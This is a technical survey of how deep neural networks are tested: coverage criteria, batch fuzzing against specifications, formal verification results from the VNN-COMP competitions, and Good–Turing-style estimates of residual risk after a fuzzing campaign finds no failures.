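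Yuan and co-authors found that NLC outperformed earlier criteria. Kim and colleagues object that adding a test can lower NLC, which violates a basic property of coverage. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the tests have exercised more of the neuron's range.

Yuan and co-authors avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the value stays at 100 because the later tests would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

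NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide a test generator that tries to increase it. They also dispute how Yuan and co-authors evaluated NLC. The evaluation assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, and scored each criterion by whether its coverage values fit this assumption. A criterion that scores well may be a good measure of diversity, but the score does not show that it helps to find failures.

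### Language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested NLC and older criteria on language models, and assessed prediction, diversity and guidance separately. The models included BERT, T5 and Llama 2, all much older than today's leading models. They tested seven criteria at various settings on three types of model, for a total of 33 cases.

One experiment tested whether coverage predicts failures, using two sets of altered copies of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. The alterations changed the model's answer in the first set but not in the second. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question left the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. The second set is a stricter control than adding ordinary inputs, because it also contains altered text.

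The harmless and harmful alterations raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models of the same type as Llama 2, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.6 with the harmful ones. Across all 33 cases, the difference averaged about 0.3 points. For some criteria, including strong activation coverage, the difference was statistically significant for every type of model, but far too small to help recognise failures. NLC mostly fell when Ren and colleagues added the harmful texts, because near-copies reduce the variance.

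Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which may have reduced the differences by diluting the effect of a single misspelled word.

Coverage did much better as a measure of diversity. In 26 of the 33 cases it rose as the inputs became more widely spread, and in 30 it rose as the classes became more evenly balanced.

Using coverage to guide the generation of new texts increased the number of adversarial texts by only 3.35% or 4.56% (Ren and colleagues give both figures). If this is the gain for a fixed number of attempts, it disappears once measuring coverage slows each attempt by more than about 5%. FuzzInsight's campaigns suggest that the slowdown can be far greater, and Ren and colleagues also warn that the benefit may not justify the computation on large models.

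The survey by Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025, but described the effect of coverage on test generation as insufficiently explored. A decisive experiment would give the same running time to a coverage-guided fuzzer, a gradient attack and a random fuzzer that keeps a random subset of its mutated images. It would then count the distinct failures each one finds.

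## Fuzzing against a written specification, and how proof differs

A specification defines failure by stating a set of allowed inputs and a property that their outputs must have. A fuzzer can then search for an allowed input whose output lacks the property, and a verifier can try to prove that no such input exists. Coverage can help the fuzzer choose inputs, but it does not define which outputs are failures.

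Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, built a fuzzer around such specifications. Each one gives a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for every input value, so the allowed inputs form a box. For a classifier, the property is that one class c* keeps the highest score:

F_{c*}(x) − F_c(x) > 0 for every other class c and every x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

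The smallest of these differences is the margin. An allowed input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample.

The paper defines c* as the network's own answer on the seed, so the property is an invariance check with stated limits. The implementation instead compares answers with the image's correct label, so a seed that the network mislabels violates its specification before any mutation.

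### Two extra layers

Zhang and Sui add two layers around the network. The layer before it moves any input value outside its bounds to the nearest bound. The layer after it checks whether the property holds and outputs the result. Neither layer has trainable weights, and the network is unchanged.

In the two-pixel network from the DLFuzz example, suppose the specification allows each pixel to move by 0.03 from the seed (0.50, 0.40). If a mutation produces (0.45, 0.42), the first layer changes it to (0.47, 0.42). The network then outputs A = 0.52 and B = 0.55. The margin is −0.03, so the last layer reports a violation.

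Part of this idea appeared earlier in *DNNV* (2021), which describes appending layers to a network to turn a property into a comparison between two outputs. An ordinary adversarial attack can then try to reverse that comparison.

Zhang and Sui use the layers to test many specifications at once. A graphics card can run a hundred small images through a network in little more time than one. The fuzzer stacks B images into a table with one row per image, and each row has its own bounds and its own class. All the rows must use the same network. The loop then runs like this:

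1. Draw B seeds from a shared pool, with probability proportional to a number called the seed's energy.
2. Choose one kind of mutation for the whole batch: gradient steps half the time, random noise 30% of the time, and a push towards the edges of the box 20% of the time.
3. Mutate every row and bring it back within its bounds.
4. Run the whole batch through the network and its two extra layers.
5. Return an input to the pool if it covered a new neuron or broke its specification. New coverage earns 10 units of energy and a violation earns 100.

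Unlike DeepHunter, this fuzzer is more likely to mutate an image again if the network misclassified it. It is ten times as likely to pick an input that broke its specification as one that only covered a new neuron.

### Scaling each mutation to its range

A fixed step size suits some bounds and not others, so Zhang and Sui set the step as a fraction s of the allowed range. Their isotropic rule uses the same step for every input value, s times the average range. Their anisotropic rule gives each value its own step, s times that value's range, or s · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

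Suppose one input value may vary over a range of 0.02 and another over 0.2, with s = 0.1. The isotropic step is 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 for both values, which is more than half of the narrow range but only about 1/18 of the wide one. The anisotropic steps are 0.002 and 0.02, each a tenth of its range. The fuzzer increases s each time it picks the same seed again.

The second rule should help most when the inputs are different physical quantities, such as a distance and an angle. If every pixel of an image is allowed to change by the same amount, the two rules give the same step.

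### Forty times the speed, four times the violations

Zhang and Sui tested six image classifiers with over 400 specifications. For comparison, they wrote a baseline in the style of DeepHunter, which has no official public code. The baseline runs one input at a time and uses a fixed step of 0.01.

The batch fuzzer had 60 seconds per network for all of that network's specifications together, while the baseline had 60 seconds for each specification. On CIFAR-100, that came to two minutes for the batch fuzzer and 199 minutes for the baseline.

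| Benchmark | Networks; specifications | Inputs per second, baseline → batch | Violations, baseline → batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3; about 44 | 79.6 → 417.9 | 19,229 → 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2; 199 | 15.2 → 524.0 | 14,562 → 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 1; 199 | 10.9 → 430.7 | 16,890 → 25,274 |

The batch figures are for the anisotropic rule. The speed gain ranges from 5 to 40 times. The gain in violations is fourfold on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, but only 50% on TinyImageNet.

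The abstract describes the fourfold gain as coming "under the same time budget", but only the time limit per specification was the same. Over the same elapsed time, the gap is much wider. After five minutes on CIFAR-100, the baseline had found about 1,500 violations and the batch fuzzer about 60,000, but by then the baseline had tried only five of the 199 specifications.

The traffic-sign result is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the gap between the two methods after an hour, which implies that the baseline found about 40,600 violations, not 19,229. If so, the batch fuzzer found less than twice as many as the baseline.

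### Hardware and search

The batch fuzzer is faster because processing one small image at a time leaves most of a graphics card idle. Speed doesn't explain why it found more violations, because the baseline ran for so much longer. At the published speeds, the baseline tested about 181,000 inputs on CIFAR-100 and the batch fuzzer about 63,000. About 98% of the batch fuzzer's inputs were violations, compared with 8% of the baseline's, so it found four times as many violations with a third as many inputs.

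The energy rule probably accounts for much of this. All the specifications for one network share a pool, so once an input breaks its specification, the fuzzer keeps returning to that input, and its variants can soon fill the batch. Sampling by energy therefore does not guarantee that every specification receives equal effort, although Zhang and Sui say that it does. The baseline, by contrast, must spend a full minute on each specification, including any that no allowed input can break.

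The extra violations may therefore come from a small number of specifications. Zhang and Sui count violating inputs but do not report how many specifications those inputs violated, which is what a developer would most want to know. DLFuzz's counts have the same weakness.

Scaling each step to its range contributed little. The anisotropic rule found 2% to 3% more violations than the isotropic rule on two benchmarks and 9% more on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, it found 38% more with s = 0.05 but 16% fewer with s = 0.3. In five repeated runs with the default s, the two rules did not differ significantly.

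Comparing the time to the first violation is not useful either. The baseline's first violation came between 60.1 and 60.2 seconds on all three benchmarks, which suggests it reported results only at the end of each 60-second window. The batch fuzzer reported its first violation within 1.2 seconds.

### A proof for two pixels

Fuzzing can find an input that violates a specification, but it cannot prove that the network satisfies the specification for every allowed input, because some always remain untested. Formal verification covers the whole set of allowed inputs at once.

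The two-pixel network is small enough to verify by hand. Near the seed (0.5, 0.4), ReLU leaves both neurons' sums unchanged, so the margin of A over B is

A − B = (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₁ + 0.3) − 0.3 = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6.

At the seed this is 0.1. If each pixel may move by up to ε, the margin is smallest when x₁ falls by ε and x₂ rises by ε, where it equals

0.1 − 3ε − 2ε = 0.1 − 5ε.

The formula holds as long as neither sum can turn negative, which is the case for every ε below 0.1.

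At ε = 0.01, the smallest margin is 0.05, so the network classifies all of the infinitely many images in the box as A. No test inside the box could find a failure. At ε = 0.021, the smallest margin is −0.005, and the corner (0.479, 0.421) is a counterexample, with A = 0.537 and B = 0.542.

Random testing could easily miss that corner, because the failing region is a small triangle that covers about 1/850 of the box. A hundred random points would probably all pass. A gradient attack would find the corner at once, because the sign of the gradient points to it.

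### Bounds and splitting

A larger network has no single formula that holds across the whole box, so verifiers usually compute bounds one layer at a time. In the two-pixel network with ε = 0.01, h₁ lies between 0.57 and 0.63 and h₂ between 0.18 and 0.22. A is therefore at least 0.57 and B at most 0.52, which again gives a margin of at least 0.05.

The bounds are exact here because A is smallest and B is largest at the same corner. If the specification instead required the two scores to add up to less than 1.14, the network would meet it, since the true maximum is 1.11. But the bounds could not prove this, because they allow a total of 0.63 + 0.52 = 1.15, even though A and B never reach their highest values at the same input.

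A verifier can tighten the bounds by cutting the box into quarters and recalculating the bounds for each one. The total then cannot exceed 1.13 in any quarter, which proves the property. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps splitting the problem until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

Verifiers can also split on a ReLU neuron whose sum is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others, treating the two cases separately. Splitting on 30 such neurons may produce about a billion combinations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

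In the terms used earlier for test oracles, bounds computed without splitting can be sound but are not complete, because they leave some true properties undecided.

### Attack first, then prove

Finding a counterexample usually takes much less computation than finding a proof, so many verifiers begin with an attack. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of NNV say that their tool first tries a fixed number of inputs and calculates bounds only if none of them breaks the specification. Some entrants have only searched for counterexamples, such as DNNF, a tool by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer listed in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

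Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent and then calculates bounds without splitting. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 specifications, as many as the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved none of the rest, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The benchmark's designers had already removed the specifications that simple bounds could prove.

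These results help interpret Zhang and Sui's counts. Their specifications come from the same family of benchmarks, and if they resemble the 2026 set, most of the CIFAR-100 specifications have no counterexamples. Their fuzzer is part of a larger tool, ACT, which also entered the competition. It found counterexamples for 14 of the CIFAR-100 specifications, fewer than half as many as SuperSimple, but Ladner and colleagues do not report how much of ACT's time went to fuzzing.

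An attack can also miss counterexamples that exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then discarded any point that a stronger attack could find, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples. The 2026 competition included 60 specifications of this kind. SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

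### Which networks verifiers can handle

The table gives the best result by a single tool on five of the 2026 benchmarks. A specification is undecided if that tool produced neither a proof nor a valid counterexample in the time allowed, which was 100 seconds per specification for CIFAR-100.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
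| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts do not measure how often the networks fail, because the designers selected the specifications partly for their difficulty.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. Some of them allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 specifications for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, although no pixel could change by more than 1/255. In the traffic-sign networks, most weights can only be +1 or −1, and at most nine of the 45 specifications could be proved because the other 36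 were false.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy somewhat. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way. One labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still label 66.04% of the test images correctly after any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.19% correctly, with proofs for 35.49%.

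### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only inside its box, so the two-pixel network can be proved correct at ε = 0.01 and still fail at ε = 0.021. The boxes that verifiers can handle may also be tiny. One 2026 benchmark tests whether a network still recognises objects in a room when the camera moves. Its example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than the movement of a real robot's camera between two pictures. The best tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 specifications.

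The specification may be wrong, for the same reasons that an invariance check can be. If c* is the network's own answer for the seed and that answer is wrong, a proof guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the box. If the true class changes inside the box, the network can satisfy the specification only by misclassifying some inputs.

The right box is even harder to write down for text. One of the competition's benchmarks takes a sentence and several rewordings of it, converts each into 30 numbers with a language model, and draws the smallest box around the results. The best tools settled all 1,080 specifications, proving 418 and disproving 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs also cover only the small classifier that reads the 30 numbers, not the language model that produced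 them.

Proofs usually describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be wrong about the network that actually runs. For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.01, the margin of 0.05 is far larger than ordinary rounding error. Close to ε = 0.02, where the smallest margin reaches zero, rounding could change the answer.

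The competition changed its rules because of such borderline cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within its bounds. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that claimed a proof. Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, each with a known correct verdict, to test tools that attempt this.

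Finally, the verifier may contain a bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave 94. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave no incorrect results and came second overall.

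Such errors can remain hidden when a benchmark contains few false specifications. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every specification in the vision-transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found these results unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the designers had removed nearly all the specifications that an attack could break, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether ACT's proofs are right. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require verifiers to output their proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

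## What a fuzzing campaign that finds no failure shows

When a verifier can neither prove nor disprove that a network meets its specification, the tester's only evidence may be a fuzzing campaign that found no failures. The tester can still use it to put an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next test would expose a failure not yet seen. How low a bound the tester can justify depends on how the fuzzer chose its tests.

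### Five hundred tests without a failure

In the simplest case, a fuzzer draws every test independently from one fixed distribution. If each test fails with probability θ, all n tests pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ.

In the two-pixel network, when each pixel may move by up to 0.021, the failing inputs fill about 0.118% of the box. The probability that 500 tests drawn uniformly at random from the box all pass is (1 − 0.00118)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, so more than half of such campaigns find no failure even though the specification is false.

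A tester who doesn't know θ can use the same formula to bound it. Setting (1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 0.6%. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of campaigns would pass all 500 tests, so 0.6% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate here, 0.118%, is about a fifth of that bound. For n clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.118% would take about 2,500 clean tests, but a campaign of that length would have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

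The probability that the failure rate is below 0.6% also depends on what the tester believed before testing, so the bound does not show that this probability is 95%. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that all failure rates are equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, it gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next test fails, or about 0.2% after 500 tests.

Counting only passes and failures also discards information. In a typical campaign where all 500 tests pass, the smallest margin between the two class scores is about 0.002, compared with 0.1 at the seed, so at least one test comes very close to failing. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the statistics of extreme observations to this kind of information to estimate the risk that a longer campaign would reveal a larger difference than any seen so far.

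### Behaviours as species

The 3/n bound depends only on the number of tests run without a failure. *STADS* (software testing as species discovery; Böhme, 2018) proposes using more of what the fuzzer observes, with methods from ecology. A sample of rainforest insects will miss some species, and statisticians have developed ways to estimate what is missing. In STADS, each test input is an individual and each kind of program behaviour is a species. For AFL, a species is the path an input takes through the program, together with whether the program crashed.

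Under this definition, if no test has crashed so far, any input that crashes the program must belong to a species the fuzzer has not yet seen. The probability that the next test crashes the program therefore cannot exceed the probability that it discovers a new species, which Böhme calls the discovery probability.

The remaining problem is to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet been observed. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about the undiscovered ones. Many paths taken by only one input each suggest that there are more to find, while a path taken by 10,000 inputs reveals little about undiscovered paths.

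### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the standard estimate while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the estimated discovery probability is

f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose ten tests produce species A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. If we take out each test in turn and check whether the other nine produced its species, only the tests that produced C and D count as discoveries, so the estimate is 2/10.

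The general argument is short. If species i has probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n independent tests is n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up over all species gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves

Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This sum is also the probability that test n discovers a new species, because the test must produce some species i (probability pᵢ) that all n − 1 earlier tests missed (probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹). The expected value of f₁/n therefore equals the probability of a discovery on test n, and very nearly equals the probability of one on test n + 1.

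The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate on a simulated code-breaking task with 17,576 possible keys, some much more common than others. In the first 2,000 messages, 1,009 different keys appeared, 802 of them only once, so the estimate was 802/2,000 = 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key not seen in the first 2,000.

Böhme's main example is a week of running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. AFL found no crash.

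| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Discovery slowed by a factor of about nine between 12 and 24 hours. The last row, which AFL normally displays, would have misled the tester by suggesting that discovery had nearly stopped after 12 hours and picked up again after 24. In the remaining six days, AFL found roughly 300 more paths in 848 million inputs, or one per 2.8 million. This fits the 24-hour estimate of one per 1.3 million, since discoveries keep getting rarer.

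The estimate is less reliable when there are few species. Suppose a tester of the two-pixel network treats the predicted class as the species, and the network predicts A in all 500 tests. No species has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true risk is 0.118%. The formula is right on average over all campaigns, including those that find a failure, but in this example it gives zero for every campaign that finds none. A tester should therefore report a confidence interval along with the estimate. Böhme describes methods for computing one.

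### Six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing

Böhme evaluated the framework on six widely used programs, running ten 100-hour AFL campaigns on each, for a total of 8.2 months. The table gives the average number of paths found, with the estimated share of all reachable paths in brackets.

| Program | 6 hours | 48 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
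| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 (95.2%) | 2,547 (99.4%) | 2,623 (99.6%) |
| openssl | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2 | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| wireshark | 427 (98.0%) | 454 (99.1%) | 456 (99.3%) |

The shares come from a related formula, Chao1, which estimates the number of undiscovered species as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. Twelve hours into the week-long example, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen exactly once and 70 seen exactly twice. That gives 447²/140 ≈ 1,427 undiscovered paths, so AFL had found 77.6% of the estimated total.

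For json and wireshark, the six-hour estimates correctly indicated that little was left to find. The estimates for the other programs were less accurate. The six-hour figures for openssl imply a total of about 1,200 paths, but AFL had found 1,356 by hour 48. For ffmpeg, they imply about 3,400, but AFL seems to have leveled off near 2,570. The 48-hour figures for libxml2 imply about 9,900 paths, but AFL found 10,846 when Böhme extended those campaigns to 800 hours.

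Böhme reports that the estimated totals came within 10% of the true value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But the "true value" is the estimate at 100 hours, so the result shows that the estimates stabilized, not that they were accurate. Chao1 is also designed as a lower bound, so it can make a campaign look closer to complete than it is.

The evidence for the discovery probability is similar. Its estimates stayed within one order of magnitude across the ten campaigns on each program but differed between programs by at least three, so one campaign is a fair guide to another of the same length. However, the ten campaigns shared a fuzzer and starting files, so their estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

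### Whether passing tests earn confidence

Böhme presents STADS as an answer to the objection that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a failure, the tester gains no confidence that none exists. He attributes this objection to Hamlet and Taylor (1990). *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, their paper, makes a narrower argument about partition testing, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into groups, for instance by which part of the code they execute, and tries one or a few from each.

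Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests meant to find failures from tests meant to show that a program is reliable. Strange inputs are good for finding failures, but they are not representative of daily use. Tests of reliability have to follow the operational distribution, which is the mix of inputs the program will receive in use. If they do, the formula above applies, and about 4.6 million passing tests give 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in a million uses. One passing test in each of 100 groups supports a bound of only about one in 25, and choosing the groups cleverly does not close that gap.

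They also compared how well the two approaches find failures. In simulations based on an earlier study, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure, and partitioning clearly helped only when some groups of inputs contained unusually many failures. This is a problem for neuron coverage, which spreads tests over a network's neurons without information about which ones are linked to errors.

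Böhme answers that the discovery probability does measure confidence and falls as a campaign continues. This is sound, but only for the next input from the fuzzer, whereas Hamlet and Taylor were concerned with the next input in use. The two are the same only if the fuzzer samples from the operational distribution, which the STADS framework allows.

With fixed sampling, the 3/n rule gives a tighter bound than the Good–Turing species estimate. After 63.6 million tests without a crash, the rule gives a limit of about 0.05 in a million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing estimate of 7 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more cautious because it counts every new path as a possible crash. That caution is useful if AFL's early tests were unlike its later ones, since the 3/n rule would then be invalid.

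The main obstacle now is finding 4.6 million independent images that represent real use, and an oracle that can judge them. Hamlet and Taylor likewise considered random testing on this scale impractical without an automatic oracle. Running the tests is much easier. Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer ran 524 inputs per second on CIFAR-100, and at that rate, 4.6 million inputs would take under two and a half hours.

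### When the fuzzer changes what it samples

All these formulas assume that the probability of each species stays the same throughout the campaign. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. Whenever it adds a seed, it starts to sample near that seed, and species that were almost unreachable can become common. The resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias.

The two-pixel network shows how large the change can be. Suppose a fuzzer moves each pixel by up to 0.01 at random. Every mutation of the original seed (0.50, 0.40) passes, however many are tested, because the network is correct on all images within that range. Now suppose the fuzzer keeps one of these mutations, (0.492, 0.408), as a seed, and later keeps one of that seed's mutations, (0.485, 0.415). Of the mutations of this last image, 13% fail.

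Böhme saw the same effect in libjpeg-turbo. Just before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL quickly found many more, and it ended the week with 5,392. Such jumps can occur when a mutation produces, by chance, a particular value that the program requires before running a whole section of code.

The bias fades in the long run, as Böhme argued in 2018, because a fuzzer that rarely finds anything new rarely adds a seed and so behaves more and more like an unguided one. But a tester has to decide when to stop well before then. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns, which use fuzzers such as AFL that are guided by coverage feedback. When the estimate reaches an acceptable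 level, the tester may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down that far. The paper proposes two new classes of estimators that account for the bias.

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues deal with the bias by shuffling the records from a stretch of a guided campaign during which the sampling changed relatively little. The shuffled records resemble an unguided campaign that sampled from the average distribution over that stretch, so the usual estimate applies. Estimates from many stretches fall roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot, and extending the line predicts how fast the fuzzer will find new code later. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with an existing method that ignores the bias. However, the method predicts only new coverage, and a fuzzer can reach new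 code without finding a failure there.

### Several new species in one test

The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. When a species is a block of code instead of a whole path, one input belongs to many species. The number of blocks seen only once, divided by the number of tests, then estimates how many new blocks the next test will reach. That number can be far higher than the probability that the test reaches any new block.

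*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program that has a long, rarely visited section. When the 100th test enters that section for the first time, the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore count the tests that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the new estimate is 3/100.

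On eight real programs, this method's median error in estimating the discovery probability was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who used it to decide when to stop would spend a seventh as much time on unnecessary testing. Its error in estimating the residual risk itself was ten to a hundred times smaller. The method is derived for fixed sampling, but Lee and Böhme also tried it on guided fuzzing, where it reduced the error in the discovery probability up to tenfold.

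The earlier finding that the estimates understate risk is compatible with the later finding that they overstate it, because adaptive bias lowers the estimate and counting many species per test raises it. A tester cannot assume that these effects cancel.

Another proposal is to wait until adaptive bias is small, using as the sign that the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. If a program had 1,000 equally likely species, this would happen after about 2,000 tests, with about 271 species seen once, 271 seen twice and 135 not yet seen. From then on, the number seen once would be an upper limit on the number still missing. Real species are far from equally likely, and the libjpeg-turbo campaign had not reached this point after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

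*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026) is a registered report, which describes experiments before their results are known. To test the proposal, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two sets of estimates agree at that point. They will also fuzz artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code, which would supply the true value that Böhme's evaluation lacked.

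### What counts as a species in a network

Unlike an ordinary program, whose paths can serve as species, a neural network has no natural species. The tester has to choose what counts as one, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

If each predicted class is a species, a digit classifier has only ten species. Once each has appeared twice, the estimate stays at zero unless a failure appears. Treating each neuron as a species causes the same problem on a small network. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, and once at least two tests have activated each one, the estimate is zero however many digits the network still misclassifies. But if each distinct list of activations is a species, almost every test finds a new species and the estimate stays close to one.

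TensorFuzz's distance rule, with its threshold L, lies between these extremes. A corresponding estimate is the share of tests whose activation vector has no other within distance L. In the earlier example with five images, one image has no neighbour within L = 0.2, so the estimate is 20%. With L = 0.05, none has a neighbour and the estimate is 100%, while with L = 0.3 all of them do and it is 0%. Five images are too few for a real estimate, but the result would still depend on L with five million.

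Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, gives some theoretical support for counting similar values as matches, rather than only identical ones. Yi proves that such a leave-one-out estimate of the probability of landing near values seen once or more has a worst-case error of the same order as when the values must match exactly. The proof assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover guided fuzzing. Yi also gives no advice on how close two activation vectors must be to count as the same behaviour.

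When neurons are the species, Lee and Böhme's correction is essential. A single photograph can activate thousands of the 14,888 neurons in VGG-16, so the plain formula could easily give an estimate above one early in a campaign. The correction counts the images that activate at least one neuron no other image activates, which keeps the estimate between zero and one.

The experiments on networks in earlier sections count the failures a fuzzer finds but do not estimate residual risk. The closest work in machine learning is *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing reasoning to data from a system's deployment. Its species are operational states, which the developer defines to capture differences relevant to reliability. It extends the reasoning to cover states with too little data as well as states that have never appeared. Finer states describe the situation more precisely but leave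 fewer examples of each, and a TensorFuzz user makes the same compromise when choosing L.

Even well-chosen species may be only weakly related to errors. Inputs that follow the same path through a program run the same instructions, so they have a good deal in common. But an adversarial image may activate mostly the same neurons as an image the network classifies correctly. A network fuzzer may therefore stop finding new species long before it has found every failure.

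### Tests that match expected use

Residual risk describes the fuzzer's next input. To estimate how often a network will fail in use, the tester has to weight each kind of input by how often it occurs there. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has these error rates:

| Kind of image | Share in use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.01% |
| Dusk | 9% | 0.5% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% |

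In use, the network fails on 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.25% of images. If a fuzzer produces the three kinds equally often, the network fails on 6.8% of the fuzzer's images. If the fuzzer produces only daylight images, the network has a 95% chance of passing 500 tests in a row, although its failure rate in use is 25 times its failure rate on daylight images.

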